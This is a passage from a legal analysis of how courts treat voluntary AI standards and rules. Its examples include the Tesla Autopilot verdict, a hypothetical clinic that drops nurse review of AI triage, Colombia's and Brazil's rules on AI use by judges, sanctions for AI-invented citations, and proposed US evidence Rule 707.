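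Because the case settled, the court will not decide what a careful chatbot company should do when a teenager talks about self-harm. Hurwitz and Lu point out that early settlements may slow the development of the law, even if they lead companies to change their products. They also raise the question of whether a plaintiff can use protections added after a lawsuit to prove that they were possible all along, which will probably come up in other cases. Courts often restrict evidence of later improvements so that companies are not punished for making them.

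In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which followed a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to cite a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE. The standard defines levels of driving automation and was not written for AI in general. At level 2, a human driver must supervise the car at all times. The plaintiffs argued that this evidence would be unfairly prejudicial, but the court allowed it. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

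Tesla could therefore tell the jury that the driver was responsible for supervising the system, but it still lost. The verdict does not show how much weight the jurors gave the standard. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do. A definition that makes a human responsible for supervision may not help a company much if its advertising suggests supervision is unnecessary.

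The SAE levels are also used in a separate class action over Tesla's advertising, in which the parties disagree about whether phrases such as "full self-driving" implied a higher level of automation than the cars had. There the standard helps to establish what Tesla's words meant to customers, not whether the cars were safe.

### An illustration: a clinic that drops its nurse reviews

Suppose an online clinic uses AI to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Its patient agreement promises that a nurse will promptly read every message the system marks as routine. Nurses review 3,000 of these a day, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each, and move six to the urgent list.

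On 1 March the clinic stops the reviews to save time but leaves the promise in the agreement. On 30 April a patient writes that he has had heartburn and a sore arm since the morning. The system marks the message as routine. That night he has a heart attack that leaves him disabled. Nobody reads the message until the next day. He sues the clinic.

| Evidence | The patient's argument | The clinic's argument |
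|---|---|---|
| The promise | The clinic broke it, and he waited for a nurse instead of calling an ambulance | The agreement allowed changes to the service and told patients to call an ambulance in an emergency |
| The nurses' records | Reviews worked: without them, the system misfiled about 360 urgent messages in 60 days | Reviews changed only 0.2% of decisions |
| The cost of review | At $50 an hour, finding an urgent message cost about $830, far less than a heart attack | The same nurses could help more patients by answering urgent messages faster |
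| NIST's framework | It calls for defined and documented oversight, but the clinic's documents described reviews that no longer took place | It is voluntary, sets no minimum level of review and accepts that some systems need no human oversight |

The promise would probably help the patient more than NIST's framework. In a contract claim, he would need to prove only that the clinic promised the reviews and that he suffered a loss because it broke that promise, not that a reasonable clinic would have kept the reviews. In a negligence claim, the promise would be evidence that the clinic itself considered the reviews a sensible precaution. His decision to wait for a nurse would also support the argument that the clinic had taken on a duty to provide one.

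The framework could still help him in a smaller way, because an expert might use it to explain to the jury why a company should assess the risk before it removes a human check. But if the clinic had tested the system for a month, recorded the results and told patients about the change, the framework would be useful evidence for the defence.

The patient might also sue the developer of the sorting system for a defective design. If a Pennsylvania court treated the software as a product, the developer could not defend the design by showing that it had followed industry standards. The developer could instead blame the clinic for removing a safeguard that the system was designed to work with.

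The patient may find it hardest to prove that a nurse would have noticed the danger. If the nurses had carefully read each message, their records would help him prove it. If they had approved most messages within seconds, the clinic could argue that a nurse would have missed this one too, but it would then have to admit that the reviews it had promised were never of much use.

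## Guidance and rules on the use of AI by lawyers and judges

Courts also have to decide how far lawyers and judges may rely on AI in their own work. Colombia's Constitutional Court consulted many voluntary texts when it reviewed a ruling by a judge who had used ChatGPT, and the country later adopted binding rules for its judges. In England and the United States, courts have relied mainly on duties that long predate AI to punish lawyers who filed invented citations.

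### Three voluntary texts

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. One of its five principles, "under user control", requires that judges and other users stay informed and in control of their choices. A judge should be able to review the data behind a result and depart from that result in a particular case. The charter also sorts uses of AI by how cautious courts should be. It encourages AI search engines for case law, recommends more research before courts use AI to predict judgments, and expresses the strongest reservations about profiling individuals in criminal cases. The charter predates ChatGPT by four years, and in December 2025 CEPEJ added its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*.

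The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to interpret its model rules of conduct. Those rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent using the tool and checking its output, but not for the time it saves them.

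UNESCO published guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals in December 2025, after finding a clear need for them in a 2023 survey of people who work in justice systems. In the survey, 44% of respondents already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO consultation draft, 2024). The final text has fifteen principles, including human oversight, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the aim as improving efficiency and access to justice without undermining human judgment.

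### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In the Colombian case, a mother whom the court calls Blanca wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive his copayments, pay for his transport to therapy and guarantee comprehensive treatment. She used the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and a municipal court ruled largely in her favour in December 2022. An appeal judge confirmed that ruling on 30 January 2023. His judgment included questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

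The Constitutional Court reviewed the case to determine whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided it. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), dated 2 August, three judges concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced the appeal judge and that he had not violated the right to due process. Before using the tool, he had set out his position, the constitutional rules and the relevant precedent, and had resolved the question of copayments.

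This reasoning depends heavily on the order of the paragraphs. A judge could consult a chatbot first, adopt its answer and then write a judgment that presents the consultation as an afterthought. The Corte Constitucional did find that the appeal judge had fallen short on transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the family's privacy because he entered no personal data.

The judgment reviews more than ten voluntary texts, including the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the G7's principles for advanced AI, the 2018 European charter and a UNESCO toolkit for judges. The court said such texts are not legally binding but are relevant when setting guidelines. Its staff translated some of these documents with DeepL, an AI tool, and disclosed this in footnotes.

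The court then set out twelve principles for judicial staff, including transparency, verification, human control and "no sustitución de la racionalidad humana" (no replacement of human reasoning). Whereas user control in the European charter protects the judge's freedom to depart from a machine's result, the Colombian principle of human control protects the people in the case, who must be able to scrutinise how a judge used AI and to bring appeals that human authorities decide.

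The court ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura), which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidelines within four months. The guidelines had to prohibit judges from using AI to replace their own reasoning when they interpret facts, weigh evidence or reach a decision. They also had to make an identifiable person answerable for AI-assisted decisions. The court extended the judgment's effects beyond the parties, and all judges and court staff who used AI had to follow the judgment's principles until the guidelines appeared.

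### What Colombia's judiciary adopted

The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) followed on 16 December. Judges and court staff must comply with it, even though its title refers to guidelines. For others in the justice system, such as lawyers, it is only guidance.

The agreement allows AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and translation, with few conditions. When judges use AI for legal research or to improve the wording of a decision, they must review the results in detail. Stricter standards of transparency, responsibility and privacy apply when AI summarises testimony or helps with the reasons for a judgment. Judges must also avoid free versions of general chatbots. One person who intervened in the case stated that the appeal judge used the free version of ChatGPT. If so, doing the same today would probably break this rule.

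When AI affects a substantive decision, the judge must disclose the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts, and mark any text the tool produced. The losing party can then see, for instance, whether the judge's prompt left out an important fact.

Parts of the agreement are hard to reconcile. One article lets judges use AI to simulate possible decisions in a specific case and to help with standard, recurring legal problems. Another requires them to assess evidence and solve legal problems without AI. A judge who asks a chatbot how a copayment dispute might end could comply with the first article but violate the second.

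International guidance clearly influenced the text. The Higher Council of the Judiciary acknowledges that it took its definitions mainly from UNESCO, the OECD and CEPEJ, and its definition of an AI system is almost a translation of the OECD's 2023 wording. It also consulted UNESCO's draft guidelines, so parts of them may have shaped a binding rule a year before UNESCO finished them.

The guidance is less likely to be the reason the rules exist. The court based its order on the constitutional right to due process, and the council had already run a survey about AI in July 2024, before the judgment. About 30% of respondents had used AI at work, and 92% thought guidelines were necessary. In August the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) welcomed the judgment as support for an approach it was already developing. The court's main contributions were probably the deadline and the minimum content.

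### Brazil's binding resolution

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, has had binding rules on AI since 2020. Its first resolution cited the 2018 European charter in the recitals. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which replaced the first resolution in July 2025, responds to the rapid development of large language models.

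The new resolution allows generative AI to draft judicial decisions. Itabira Online reports that the judge must interpret, verify and review the draft, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who supervised the resolution, promised that nobody would be "judged by a robot", but keeping that promise depends on judges actually reviewing the drafts before they sign them.

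| | Colombia, 2024 agreement | Brazil, 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in decisions | May assist, but judges may not decide or give reasons based exclusively on its answers | May write a draft |
| The judge's task | Check that results are true, relevant and sufficient | Interpret, verify and review the draft |
| Disclosure to the parties | Required, including the prompts | At the judge's discretion |
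| Internal record | No automatic log required | The court's system automatically logs the use |
| Responsibility | The judge | The judge |

Colombia relies on judges to disclose their use of AI honestly, and a judge who wants to avoid the paperwork can omit their use of a chatbot with little risk of detection. Brazil's log doesn't depend on judges' honesty, but it cannot record what a judge types into a private phone, and the parties may never see the log. Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone.

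### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. The leading English decision on this, from June 2025, covered two sets of proceedings. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI improperly, but the High Court did not accept her explanation. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

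Looking up 45 cases at four minutes each would have taken the solicitor three hours.

The court reviewed guidance on AI from regulators, professional bodies and the judiciary, but based its decision on existing duties. Lawyers must act competently and must not mislead the court or put forward arguments they cannot properly support. The court also has an inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

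The judges thought guidance alone was not enough, because lawyers were not following it. They therefore called on the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply, and warned that courts would examine in future cases whether they had done so. This is the newest part of the decision, as it extends scrutiny from the lawyer who filed the false citation to the people who could have prevented it. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* cites the misuse of AI in the High Court as evidence of the need for standards, although the lawyers in these cases had failed to follow existing standards.

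Colombia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer on similar facts in 2026 (decision AC739-2026). El Cronista reports that he filed a document containing non-existent legal information that AI had generated and he had not verified. The judicial council's agreement does not bind lawyers, so the sanction probably rested on their general duties.

The best-known count of such cases is a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which listed more than 700 decisions worldwide by the end of 2025. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves. Professional guidance for lawyers does not apply to them, and they may not have access to a legal database for checking citations.

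### Where guidance added something new

The duty to check citations predates AI guidance. In June 2023, a year before the ABA's opinion, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, relying on a rule that requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a court document. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against a special rule.

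The ABA's opinion is more useful on confidentiality and fees, where a careful lawyer might not see how an old duty applies. A lawyer who would never show a client's file to a stranger may not realise that pasting it into a chatbot can have a similar effect. Even if published advice creates no new offence, it also makes it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance when something goes wrong.

Disclosure is more clearly a new duty. Judges have long used drafts and research by their clerks without telling the parties, so Colombia's requirement to publish prompts goes well beyond tradition. There is no international consensus on disclosure. New Zealand's court guidelines, for example, do not require lawyers to disclose AI use unless the court asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Colombia's Constitutional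 Court could have derived a disclosure duty from due process alone, since parties cannot challenge reasoning they do not know about. The voluntary texts made the duty easier to formulate, and the council's agreement then supplied most of the detail.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence

AI output can also be used as evidence. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, so a judge can also examine an expert's use of AI. But a party might instead present the output through a witness who only ran a face-recognition system and doesn't know how it works, a situation Rule 702 does not clearly cover.

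Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. The federal judiciary published a first version in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On 7 May 2026, its advisory committee decided not to move forward for the time being. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee revised the text and planned to have technology experts and others examine it at its autumn meeting. Proskauer reports that the committee above it also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

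Commenters disagreed about whether the rule is needed. Some saw no problem yet and preferred to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many also thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence, because nobody can cross-examine software. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The expert would not have to approve the output or be able to override it. The party might still present the output at trial without the expert, so the committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that the output is reliable.

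The proposal extends an existing rule on expert testimony and, apart from its definition of AI, owes little to voluntary AI frameworks. Furman notes that this definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which still follows the OECD's 2019 wording and so does not mention generated content. A party presenting a chatbot's written analysis could therefore argue that the rule does not apply.
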